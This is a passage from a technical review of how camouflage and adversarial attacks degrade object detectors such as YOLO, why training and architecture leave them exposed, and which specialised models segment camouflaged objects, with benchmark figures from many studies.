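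The loss depended on the kind of camouflage. The detector scored 54.1 on vehicles covered with foliage and 60.4 on those under netting, both of which break up the outline. It scored 75.4 on vehicles with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves most of the shape visible. This last group included only four of the seven vehicle types, so its higher score may be partly due to which types were included.

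Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add camouflage to a quarter of the training photographs. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering 44% of the points lost to camouflage, and did not reduce accuracy on uncamouflaged vehicles. Drawing black bars across the training photographs instead raised the score to 62.6, so nearly half of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles rather than from realistic camouflage.

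The same generator imitated multi-spectral camouflage poorly, and the score for that group fell from 75.4 to 70.9. Stein and colleagues then tuned the generator on 14 pairs of images and increased the share of edited photographs to half, and the score rose to 79.8. But the overall score on camouflaged vehicles was then only 64.9, so this training improved detection of multi-spectral camouflage at the expense of other kinds.

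### Missed, misplaced or mislabelled

A low mAP does not identify which kind of error the detector made. If a detector finds a lizard but labels it "frog", the evaluator counts both a missed lizard and a false detection of a frog.

Poorly placed boxes account for only part of YOLO's losses. On COD10K-D, YOLOv8-L scored 9.4 when a correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.75, and 16.8 when 0.5 was enough. Even with the looser requirement, it missed most of the possible score. Poorly placed boxes were a bigger problem for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, whose score rose from 5.0 to 21.0 under the looser requirement.

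Xin and colleagues conclude that detectors mostly find camouflaged objects but give them the wrong class. In their test that ignored classes, boxes from Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone had an average overlap of 95.7%. But the test used region proposals, which also cover clearly defined parts of the background. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these proposals with segmentation results is meaningless. With enough proposals, one is likely to fit the object even if the detector never reports it.

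There is better evidence that a model can learn to locate such objects. Liang and colleagues turned the outlines from four specialised segmentation models into boxes, and the best model's boxes reached an AP50 of 81.5. These models do not have to name what they outline, so the result fits the view that naming is harder than locating, but it doesn't show that YOLO finds the same objects.

Misclassification is also the most likely explanation for the losses on military vehicles. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, and six of the seven types have similar turrets, barrels and tracks. Stein and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to recognition, but they did not report a score that ignores classes.

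Detectors are less likely to confuse broad classes such as "car" and "person" with other classes, and missed objects seem to matter more for them. In *ComplicitSplat* (2025), giving a simulated car a grass texture lowered YOLOv3's AP50 from 79.2 to 48.5. Recall fell by about as much, from 79.7% to 48.1%. Since AP and recall stayed so close, false "car" detections can have played little part in the drop. YOLOv3 must have missed the car more often, or occasionally labelled it as something else.

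Detectors are more likely to miss camouflaged objects when they are small. In their first experiment, with a single grey camouflage suit, Van der Burg and colleagues found that confidence fell to 0.8 when the figure was about 40 pixels high in the dunes and 60 in the street, and kept falling as the figure shrank. Liang and colleagues found that the smallest version of their model scored 64.2 on mildly camouflaged objects and 39.0 on severely camouflaged ones. Small size also raises an object's severity rating in their study, so the 25-point drop does not come from camouflage alone.

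### Weak evidence and overridden evidence

A detector's output looks the same whether it misses a pedestrian because of camouflage or an attack, but the images differ. An adversarial perturbation δ overrides the evidence of the pedestrian in the pixels without removing it, so subtracting δ would recover an image on which the detector works. A patch leaves much of the evidence intact in the uncovered parts of the body.

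A camouflaged object differs only weakly from its background in edges, contrast and texture, so people tend to struggle with the same images as the detector. Camouflage adds no perturbation δ that a filter could remove, so there is no clean version of the image to recover. A hare that matches the rock behind it gives every detector less information, whereas an adversarial attack designed for one detector may not work on another.

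The suit with dune-coloured blotches doesn't fit neatly into either group. Nobody had optimised it against YOLO, and it was not the hardest suit for people to find in the street, but its strong contrasts disrupted the detector at close range. The bold stripes on military trucks might work in a similar way. An unfamiliar pattern can therefore disrupt a detector even when the object is visible and nobody has optimised the pattern to do so.

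A lower confidence threshold can recover some objects when camouflage has weakened the evidence for them but not removed it. Van der Burg and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.25 or so, and in their first experiment the detector still did not mistake any part of the background for a person, but they used only two background photographs. A drone searching a whole forest at such a threshold could produce many false alarms, and a test set with a camouflaged object in every image would underestimate their number.

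## Why training and architecture leave detectors exposed

Researchers have proposed several reasons why detectors fail on attacked and camouflaged images, but they have not settled on one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on the mechanism of adversarial examples even for neural networks in general. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are relevant because a detector's backbone is often a classifier without its last layer. These results still need to be checked on detectors.

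### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who may change every input by ε can choose each direction to match the sign of the weight, so that no change cancels another. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score shifts by

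ε · m · n

A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 inputs. If their values run from 0 to 1, the budget is 4/255 and the mean absolute weight is 0.0001, the shift is

(4/255) × 0.0001 × 1,228,800 ≈ 1.93

Suppose this model reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.60, which corresponds to a score of 0.41 before the sigmoid. The attack lowers that score to −1.52, and the confidence drops to about 0.18, below the usual threshold of 0.25. If the signs are random instead, most changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by ε · m · √n, or about 0.002, which barely changes the confidence.

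This explains why shuffling the DAG perturbations made them harmless. It also fits an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on attacked images. Training with random noise of the same size as the attack left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

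However, real networks are not linear. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) studied small networks made of many linear pieces and found every point where the slope changes along the straight line between an image and its attacked copy. The line crossed many pieces, and the slope along it differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary networks, so they were more linear, which fits poorly with the theory that linearity makes networks vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples.

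More inputs don't necessarily produce a larger shift. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of inputs, n, but if the model spreads the same total weight over all the pixels, the average weight, m, falls to a quarter and the shift stays the same.

Only the argument's contrast between coordinated and random changes still holds. PGD recalculates the slope at every step, so it doesn't need the slope to stay constant. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why a trained network gives weight to patterns that people can't see.

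### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns are useful. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average:

E [y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

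E [min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A fragile feature, which the paper calls "non-robust", is useful for prediction but stops being useful when the input is changed adversarially. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns fragile features as readily as robust ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and altered each one slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data are likely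 to learn similar fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples may have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found evidence that quirks of individual networks may be one. They checked whether each attack on a network also changed the output of four copies trained from different random starting points. Small perturbations often affected only the network under attack, while larger ones mostly exploited features that the copies shared.

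The quirks were also easy to disturb. Crawford and colleagues computed perturbations designed not to affect the copies, then randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the images. The attacked network returned to the correct label in 86% of cases, compared with 4.5% for ordinary perturbations. A similar fragility may explain why shrinking the images undid part of TOG's attack on YOLOv3.

Researchers also disagree about how far the fragile features reflect general properties of objects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found them of little use outside supervised learning, which suggests they are more like shortcuts to a label.

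A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer that outputs d numbers can keep at most d features completely separate. Networks store more than that by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the layer's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j)

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with "person" by 0.1. An attacker who lowers each of them by 0.2 lowers the reading for "person" by 1 without touching that feature directly. This is the adding-up argument again, inside the network.

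In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on small networks with too few dimensions for their classes. The perturbations found by PGD pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features became more similarly arranged. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

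Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in larger classifiers trained to resist attacks. They couldn't test whether reducing superposition makes such a network more robust, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in it directly. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links the two theories by proposing that training on attacked images makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to share the space. Features may be less crowded in detectors, at least in the last layer, because a detector trained on COCO has only 80 classes to separate, whereas some ImageNet classifiers must separate 1,000 using 512 numbers.

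### Texture and local shape

Texture is a more familiar candidate for what networks rely on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while the networks classified it as an elephant. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined training and architecture as possible sources of the bias, and found that replacing convolution with self-attention made no substantial difference. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that, in a later comparison of 52 networks, some newer ones relied more on shape, though still less than people did.

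Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the test was unfair. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, and it brought pieces of the other object's outline with it. They removed one kind of information at a time instead, and measured how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept:

| Viewer | Local shape removed |
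|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 65% |
| People | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues removed local shape by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the squares. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with a 3 × 3 grid, which destroys the overall outline but preserves larger parts. It kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces the dependence.

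The result for texture is less certain because, by the study's own measures, the filter left about half of the texture in place. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, which matters for detectors on drones.

Tests on detectors have given mixed results. *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection* (2024) trained detectors to rely more on shape. On metal parts, this raised Faster R-CNN's mAP by 11% but lowered RetinaNet's by 8%. With carefully tuned image augmentation, RetinaNet gained 6.5% and Faster R-CNN less than 1%. Texture reliance is therefore a weakness in some detectors, but how much it matters depends on the rest of the training.

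Dependence on local shape could help to explain why both printed patterns and camouflage can fool detectors. A patch on a shirt adds strong false shapes without changing the wearer's outline, and disruptive colouring creates misleading edges within the body's outline. The dune-coloured blotches that confused YOLOv4-tiny at close range fit this explanation, although nobody has tested it on them.

### Backbones trained on clean images

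Most backbones learn from clean classification images, and nothing in that training discourages fragile features. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found that the backbone affects robustness more than the detection head does. They trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR (a DETR variant) on attacked images, starting from backbones that had also been trained on attacked images. Under an attack on the classification loss, the three detectors scored between 25.2 and 27.7 AP50 with a ResNet-50 backbone, despite their very different heads, and between 31.7 and 32.4 with a ConvNeXt backbone.

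Attacks also transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between detectors with the same head. Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt backbone had an AP50 of 55.4 on clean images. Attacks computed on FCOS with the same backbone lowered this to 36.3, while attacks computed on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered it only to 41.0. The difference was much smaller for DN-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, which scored 34.0 under attacks from FCOS with the same backbone and 35.3 under attacks from DN-DETR with a ConvNeXt backbone.

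Li and colleagues suggest that errors grow as they pass through the layers, so stopping them early helps. They trained only half of a classifier's layers on attacked images. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they trained the earlier half and 9.9% when they trained the later half.

In all three detectors, the attack mainly caused missed objects and background mistaken for objects. Confusion between classes was less important. Small objects had the lowest scores, as these strict AP figures show:

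| Detector | Small, clean | Small, attacked | Large, clean | Large, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 |
| FCOS | 16.4 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 | 5.3 | 49.6 | 26.7 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that robustness for each object size follows accuracy on clean images is only partly true. Small objects were harder to detect to begin with, and the detectors also kept less of their clean score on them, about 40% compared with about 55% on large objects.

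These results describe detectors trained on attacked images, and ordinary detectors may behave differently. Early attacks on ordinary detectors often failed to transfer even between models with the same type of backbone. But changing the architecture doesn't remove the vulnerability. In *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026) tested YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETR on images containing adversarial patches, and the models scored 0.15 and 0.17 mAP respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. RT-DETR preserved more correct detections but mislabelled more objects (406, compared with 123 for YOLO11).

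Clean pre-training probably doesn't cause the vulnerability. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, say they trained all their detectors from scratch, yet an attack on the classification loss still cut the standard model's mAP from 72.1 to 1.5. Li and colleagues describe the same work as using pre-trained backbones, so this evidence is uncertain. But training a detector from scratch on clean images wouldn't discourage fragile features either. The main argument against clean pre-training is that pre-training on attacked images instead makes later robust training work much better.

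### Evidence from outside the box

The scores of a YOLO candidate can depend on pixels far from its box. This helps when the surroundings are informative, as when a road makes a car more likely, but it also lets an attacker alter an object's scores by changing pixels elsewhere in the image.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, put a patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top-left corner of PASCAL VOC images. They used only images where the patch overlapped no object of the class under attack. They computed one patch per class to lower the probability of that class, and ignored false detections at the patch when scoring. YOLOv2's mAP fell from 76.85 to 56.24. The drop varied greatly by class, with AP falling from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes but only from 77.4 to 77.1 for dining tables. In a similar test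 with a new patch for each image, white squares, random noise and cut-outs of other objects had almost no effect.

Saha and colleagues then limited how much context the detector could use. They replaced the filters in the later layers with ones that cover a single cell, and the patch stopped working altogether. However, the detector's mAP on clean images was only 59.6, barely better than the normal detector's under attack. A gentler method penalised the detector during training whenever regions outside a box influenced its score. This kept mAP on clean images at 76.1 and reduced the drop in mAP under attack from 20.6 points to 11.3.

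These experiments are good evidence that long-range connections make such attacks possible. They don't show that the patch exploits the detector's knowledge of scenes, because an ordinary object cut from another picture had no effect in the same corner. The patch may instead send a disruptive signal through the connections that normally carry context. Context can also help the defender, as *Connecting the Dots* (2020) showed by using violations of context to detect attacks. This generally worked better in images with more objects.

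### Two tasks in one network

A detector uses the same backbone to classify objects and place boxes around them. Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of the classification and box losses with respect to each pixel. The gradients differed in size and often in direction, so a pixel change that increased one loss could reduce the other. Even so, attacks on either loss reduced performance on both tasks.

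This matters most when developers train a detector on attacked images. Zhang and Wang first used attacks on the combined loss, and the resulting detector scored 18.3 mAP under an attack on the classification loss. When they instead computed a separate attack for each task and trained on whichever raised the total loss more, the score rose to 29.1. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also found that attacking the total loss worked poorly in its training method.

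Other studies also found differences between the tasks. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) plotted attacked images for YOLOv4 on a two-dimensional map. Attacks on the classification and box losses formed separate groups, while attacks on objectness partly overlapped with both, though such a map can distort the distances between images. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reported that detectors trained to resist attacks placed boxes much more reliably than they classified objects.

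The conflict between the two tasks may matter little in practice, though. Li and colleagues retested Zhang and Wang's method with smaller attack steps and found no advantage over training on the combined loss. Under an attack on the classification loss, Faster R-CNN scored 18.2 AP50 when trained with the separate attacks and 19.0 when trained with the combined one. SSD scored 19.6 and 20.7. Having two tasks gives an attacker more than one way to cause an error, but disagreement between them doesn't explain why either is vulnerable.

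### What the training data leave out

Detector training treats every place without a label as background. Saha and colleagues describe YOLO training as pushing objectness towards zero at background locations. Versions without objectness are trained to give low class scores there instead. If an image has two labelled pedestrians, at most 20 of YOLO26's 8,400 candidates are trained to detect them, and the rest are trained as background.

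Suppose a training image shows three people and the annotators miss the one in camouflage. The detector then learns to ignore that person. Camouflage makes such omissions more likely because it also hides objects from annotators. It is uncertain how often this happens in large datasets, so its effect on detectors remains an inference.

There is better evidence that a shortage of camouflaged training examples weakens detectors. Adding generated camouflage to the training photographs restored part of the accuracy that Stein and colleagues' detector had lost. Unfamiliar paint can hurt detection in the same way, as the random roof patterns did in Woo and Lee's tests.

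More training examples can't solve the whole problem, because a camouflaged image still contains only faint evidence of the object. Adding ordinary photographs also doesn't protect against a computed attack, because the attacker can compute a new pattern for the retrained detector.

### Which causes explain which failures

Small changes that add up, fragile features and superposition explain how an attacker can override clear evidence of an object, but not why a detector misses a hare on rock that matches its fur. Long-range context explains how a patch can affect the detection of an object some distance away from it. Clean pre-training and conflicting losses mainly explain why robust training is difficult, rather than why attacks exist.

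Camouflaged objects are hard to detect because the image contains little evidence of them, and a shortage of camouflaged training examples makes the problem worse. Two of the proposed causes apply to both camouflage and adversarial attacks. A detector that relies on local shape and texture can miss an object when a patch adds false cues or when camouflage hides the real ones. Training also makes "background" the default prediction, so an object goes unreported if an attack pushes its score below the detection threshold or camouflage keeps the score from reaching it.

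## Models built to find camouflaged objects

Researchers have designed models to find objects that general detectors miss. These models amplify faint differences between an object and its background. Nearly all are segmentation models, which output a mask that scores each pixel from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to belong to a camouflaged object.

### Scoring a mask

Suppose a hare covers 1,000 pixels of a photograph that measures 352 by 352. A model marks 1,200 pixels, of which 800 belong to the hare. Precision is 800/1,200, or 0.67, and recall is 800/1,000, or 0.80. The Dice score and the F-measure both combine precision and recall:

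Dice = 2 × correct pixels / (marked pixels + true pixels) = 1,600 / 2,200 = 0.73

F = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall) = 0.69

Here β² is 0.3, a common choice that gives precision more weight than recall. A variant, the weighted F-measure, also accounts for where the errors lie.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the predicted mask and the true mask over all pixels. The model got 600 of 123,904 pixels wrong, so its MAE is 0.005. A blank mask would score 0.008, which is nearly as good, even though it misses the hare. A low MAE is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a small object.

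The structure measure, the score that papers usually list first, is the average of two parts:

S = ½ · S_object + ½ · S_region

S_object is high if the predicted mask's values are uniformly high on the object and uniformly low elsewhere. For S_region, the evaluator divides the image into four parts at the object's centre and compares the predicted mask with the ground truth in each part. A perfect mask scores 1.

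### Searching, zooming and sharpening

SINet (2020) detects camouflaged objects in two stages, search and identification. Its backbone first computes features at several levels of detail, and a search module combines them into a rough map of where an object might be. The network uses this map to strengthen the features in the likely area, and an identification module turns the strengthened features into the final mask. The second stage can concentrate on a small part of the image, but it depends on the search module finding the right part.

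ZoomNet (2022) processes the same image at several sizes and merges the results. An enlarged copy preserves thin legs and faint outlines, while a reduced one makes it easier to compare an object with its wider surroundings. ZoomNet uses the same sizes for every image. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where Camouflage Breaks*, developed CamoBreak, a model that chooses where to zoom. It makes a rough mask and measures how closely the marked region resembles a ring of background around it. If the only feature is brightness, and it varies by the same amount σ in both regions, the resemblance is

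R = exp[−(μ_object − μ_background)² / (8σ²)]

where μ is the average brightness. With σ at 20, a hare of brightness 120 scores 0.99 against rock of brightness 125 and 0.02 against snow of brightness 230. CamoBreak repeats the measurement with wider rings, also measures the contrast along the boundary, and uses the results to choose up to three crops of the original image. It then decides pixel by pixel how far to replace the old mask with the one from the crop.

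On average over four datasets, the crops raised the F-measure from 0.852 to 0.893. They helped most with small objects, where the score on COD10K rose from 0.705 to 0.817. The measurement of camouflage contributed less. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and retrained the model, the F-measure was still 0.883, so most of the benefit seems to come from looking more closely at the likely area. Removing only one part of the measurement gave slightly lower scores than removing all of it, between 0.876 and 0.881, so these tests don't show that each part is useful on its own.

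Other models amplify edges and fine texture. FEDER (2023) uses wavelets, which separate coarse from fine variation, and reconstructs the object's edges as an additional task. A simple filter of this type appears in RobustCODLite, a small model by Sayem (2026), in *COD10K-C*. It subtracts from each pixel x the average of the 5 × 5 square around it:

F(x) = |x − average(x)|

Smooth areas come out near zero, while edges and fine texture remain. This can reveal a moth whose wing pattern is slightly finer than the bark's texture, but it also amplifies that texture. The network still has to learn which of the remaining details belong to an object.

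Depth can separate an animal from a background of the same colour. Niu and colleagues add a depth map to the photograph, which raises their model's structure measure on COD10K from 0.880 to 0.889. A network estimates the depth map from the same photograph, so the map contains no new measurement of the scene. The gain must come from what that network has learned about shapes, and it should be smallest for animals that lie flat against a surface.

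### Adapting larger models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a general segmentation model trained on more than a billion masks. A user prompts it with a point or a box, and it outlines the object there. When the object is camouflaged, it is hard to know where to put the prompt. Grounded SAM uses a text-guided detector to place the box. *CFCamo* (Li, Yoshie and Ieiri, 2026) reports a structure measure of 0.764 for Grounded SAM on COD10K. This is slightly below SINet's 0.776.

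Liang and Yang (2025), in *Promoting SAM for Camouflaged Object Detection via Selective Key Point-based Guidance*, leave SAM unchanged and train a small network to choose the points:

1. A grid divides the image, and the centre of each cell becomes a candidate point.
2. The small network estimates the probability that each point lies on a camouflaged object.
3. An algorithm picks positive points that are far apart, first from those above 0.9 and then from those between 0.75 and 0.9.
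4. It pairs each positive point with the two nearest points below 0.5, which tell SAM where the background begins.
5. SAM draws a mask, receives that mask as a further prompt, and draws the final one.

The small network only has to locate the object roughly, and SAM outlines it. SAM-Adapter (2023) instead tunes SAM itself by adding a small number of trainable parameters. *LAD-COD* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that receives the image and an instruction to segment the camouflaged object. The language model's output prompts SAM's mask decoder and helps select relevant image features. A separate visual branch, trained on camouflage, supplies the fine detail.

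Diffusion models generate the mask from noise. Training adds random noise to the true mask, and the network learns to remove it using the photograph as a guide. At run time, the network starts from pure noise and refines the mask over several steps. CamoDiffusion works this way, while the newer CODiff needs only one step.

### Six years of scores on COD10K

The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and *When Does Resolution Help a Frozen Backbone?* (2026), which introduced SALT-DINOv3. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are general-purpose image backbones trained without labels.

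| Model | Year | Main idea | Structure measure | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet | 2020 | Search, then identify | 0.776 | 0.043 |
| ZoomNet | 2022 | Several image sizes | 0.838 | 0.029 |
| FEDER | 2023 | Wavelets and edges | 0.822 | 0.032 |
| SAM-Adapter | 2023 | Light tuning of SAM | 0.883 | 0.025 |
| CamoDiffusion | 2025 | Mask refined from noise | 0.883 | 0.019 |
| LAD-COD | 2026 | SAM with a language model | 0.898 | 0.017 |
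| DepthSAM | 2026 | SAM with geometric structure | 0.920 | 0.014 |
| SALT-DINOv3 | 2026 | Adapted general backbone | 0.932 | – |
| CamoBreak with DINOv2 | 2026 | Chosen close-ups | 0.934 | 0.011 |

Better backbones account for a large part of this progress. CamoBreak scores 0.868 with ResNet-50, the backbone SINet uses. Switching to DINOv2 adds another 0.066, about two-fifths of the total rise since SINet. SALT-DINOv3 uses a single pass without close-ups and comes within 0.002 of the best score. Song and colleagues report that LAD-COD had the best value on every measure they used, but their comparison leaves out DepthSAM and other models with strong recent backbones.

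These accuracy comparisons don't include frame rates, so they don't show which models run in real time. Some designs clearly need a lot of computation. SAM has over 600 million parameters, compared with 7.2 million for RobustCODLite, and CamoBreak may process four views of one image. A drone would also have to produce a mask for every frame on much weaker hardware than the graphics cards used in these studies.

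### What motion adds

Movement can reveal an animal even when it matches its background. Some video models compute optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has shifted between frames, and use it to find regions that move differently from their surroundings. Others pass features from one frame to the next. Both approaches work less well when the camera moves or the animal stays still.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAMotion*, tested 18 models on a new collection of 474 videos of 151 species, in which 93.4% of the objects move or change shape. The table shows the three strongest models:

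| Model | Uses motion | Structure measure | Weighted F | Dice | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGINet | No | 0.774 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.031 |
| ZoomNeXt | Yes | 0.779 | 0.593 | 0.626 | 0.033 |
| EMIP | Yes | 0.761 | 0.583 | 0.617 | 0.035 |

HGINet, which processes each frame separately, was best on four of the six measures in the full comparison. But it received images of 512 by 512 pixels, while ZoomNeXt received 384 by 384, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motion. Two versions of ZoomNeXt trained on the same collection allow a better comparison. The video version scored 0.779 and the still-image version 0.774, so using motion improved the score by only 0.005.

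The choice of training images mattered much more. When Yao and colleagues trained the still-image version on COD10K instead, it achieved a structure measure of 0.836 on CAMotion's test frames, higher than any of the 18 models in the main comparison. CAMotion has 23,253 annotated training frames, but they come from 359 videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. COD10K's 3,040 training photographs probably vary more. A video model trained on both might make better use of motion than these results suggest.

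Motion seems more useful on MoCA-Mask, an older video benchmark with mostly tiny objects, where ZoomNeXt scored 0.734 and HGINet 0.677. But the test set has only 16 videos.

### Photographs with nothing to find

The rise in scores on COD10K was measured on test images that all contain a camouflaged object. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* used its OPC16K dataset to test models on 1,000 empty scenes and 2,000 images of objects that are not camouflaged. The table gives the percentage of these images in which each model wrongly reported a camouflaged object, before and after retraining on a mixture of empty scenes, images of camouflaged objects and images of objects that are not camouflaged.

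| Model | Empty scene, original | Visible object, original | Empty scene, retrained | Visible object, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoDiffusion | 95.3 | 100 | 8.4 | 18.2 |
| RUN | 94.8 | 100 | 7.6 | 21.8 |
| USCNet | 20.2 | 78.4 | 17.9 | 32.1 |
| SINet | – | – | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| VSCode | – | – | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| OPCNet | – | – | 5.0 | 18.1 |

The original RUN and CamoDiffusion models marked something in almost every image. Some designs make this unavoidable. For example, Liang and Yang's algorithm gives SAM the highest-scoring point as a positive prompt even when no point scores above 0.75.

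The figures may overstate how much the models marked. In the retrained comparison, an image counts as empty only if the model labels every pixel as background, so a few stray pixels can produce a false positive. If the original models were scored by the same rule, some of their errors may have been small patches that an operator could filter out by size. Marking a clearly visible animal is also a less serious error than marking bare ground.

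OPCNet, the remedy proposed with the dataset, first estimates whether the image contains any object. If so, it compares the object's features with the background's to estimate whether the object is camouflaged. If either probability is low, it weakens the mask's features before drawing the final mask. OPCNet had the lowest error rate on empty scenes, but VSCode made about half as many errors as OPCNet on visible objects. Most of the improvement came from the training images, since RUN's error rate on empty scenes fell from 94.8% to 7.6% without OPCNet's design.

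Training a model to leave empty images blank also makes it miss some camouflaged objects. OPCNet correctly classified 93.0% of the images that contained one, and the retrained RUN 89.2%. Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when hidden objects are rare. If 10 of 1,000 drone images show a hidden person and the rest are empty, OPCNet would raise about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones at these rates.

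Li and colleagues made a stricter comparison by digitally removing the object from each test image and filling the gap with plausible background. Seg-R1, a vision-language model that prompts SAM 2, still marked something in 38% of the edited COD10K images, although its instructions allowed it to answer that there was nothing. To correct this, Li and colleagues trained their own model, CFCamo, on pairs of original and edited images. Apart from smaller rewards for format and accuracy, each pair of answers earned:

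| Answer to original | Answer to edited copy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Nothing | 4 |
| Object | Object | 0 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing | Object | −3 |

A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero. CFCamo answered correctly on both images in 87.7% of the COD10K pairs, compared with 48.5% for Seg-R1. A version trained only on original images did so in just 1.4%, because it reported an object almost everywhere. Yet on the standard COD10K test, that version had a structure measure of 0.879, slightly higher than the 0.875 of the version trained on pairs, so a high score on that test does not show that a model can recognise an empty scene.

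The success of CFCamo is less certain. The same program removed the objects from the training and test images, and the originals never went through it, so CFCamo may have learned to recognise traces of the editing as well as the absence of an animal. A test on real photographs of empty scenes would show whether it can recognise an empty scene without those traces.

### Blur, noise and compression

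In practice, cameras also produce worse images than those in COD10K. Sayem applied eight types of damage at five strengths to the 2,026 test images and measured the Dice score. SINet-v2 is an improved SINet, and PFNet is designed to suppress distracting parts of the background.

| Model | Clean | Fog | JPEG compression | Noise | Gaussian blur | Motion blur | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
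| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.566 | 0.580 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.611 | 0.477 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.573 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.626 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.632 |

Fog, darkness and low contrast lowered scores only slightly, probably because they change neighbouring pixels in much the same way and preserve the pattern of differences between them. Blur removes fine differences, and noise obscures them. Fine differences are often the only evidence of a camouflaged object, so SINet-v2 lost a quarter of its score under motion blur.

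RobustCODLite kept 92.3% of its clean score on average, compared with 87.7% for SINet-v2, though SINet-v2 still had the higher average score. The advantage came mainly from training on damaged images. When trained without them, RobustCODLite kept 86.5%, and a plain network with the same backbone kept 84.7%, about as much as ZoomNet. But Sayem trained RobustCODLite on the same eight types of damage that appear in the test, whereas the other models used their published weights. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to cope with types of damage it was trained on, but not how well RobustCODLite would handle others.

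### Synthetic camouflage

More varied training images would help with several of these problems, but real ones are slow to label. Annotators took 3 to 20 minutes to outline the objects in each CAMotion frame, and more than 60% of the first attempts failed inspection. This failure rate also supports the suspicion that people miss or misdraw camouflaged objects when they label ordinary datasets.

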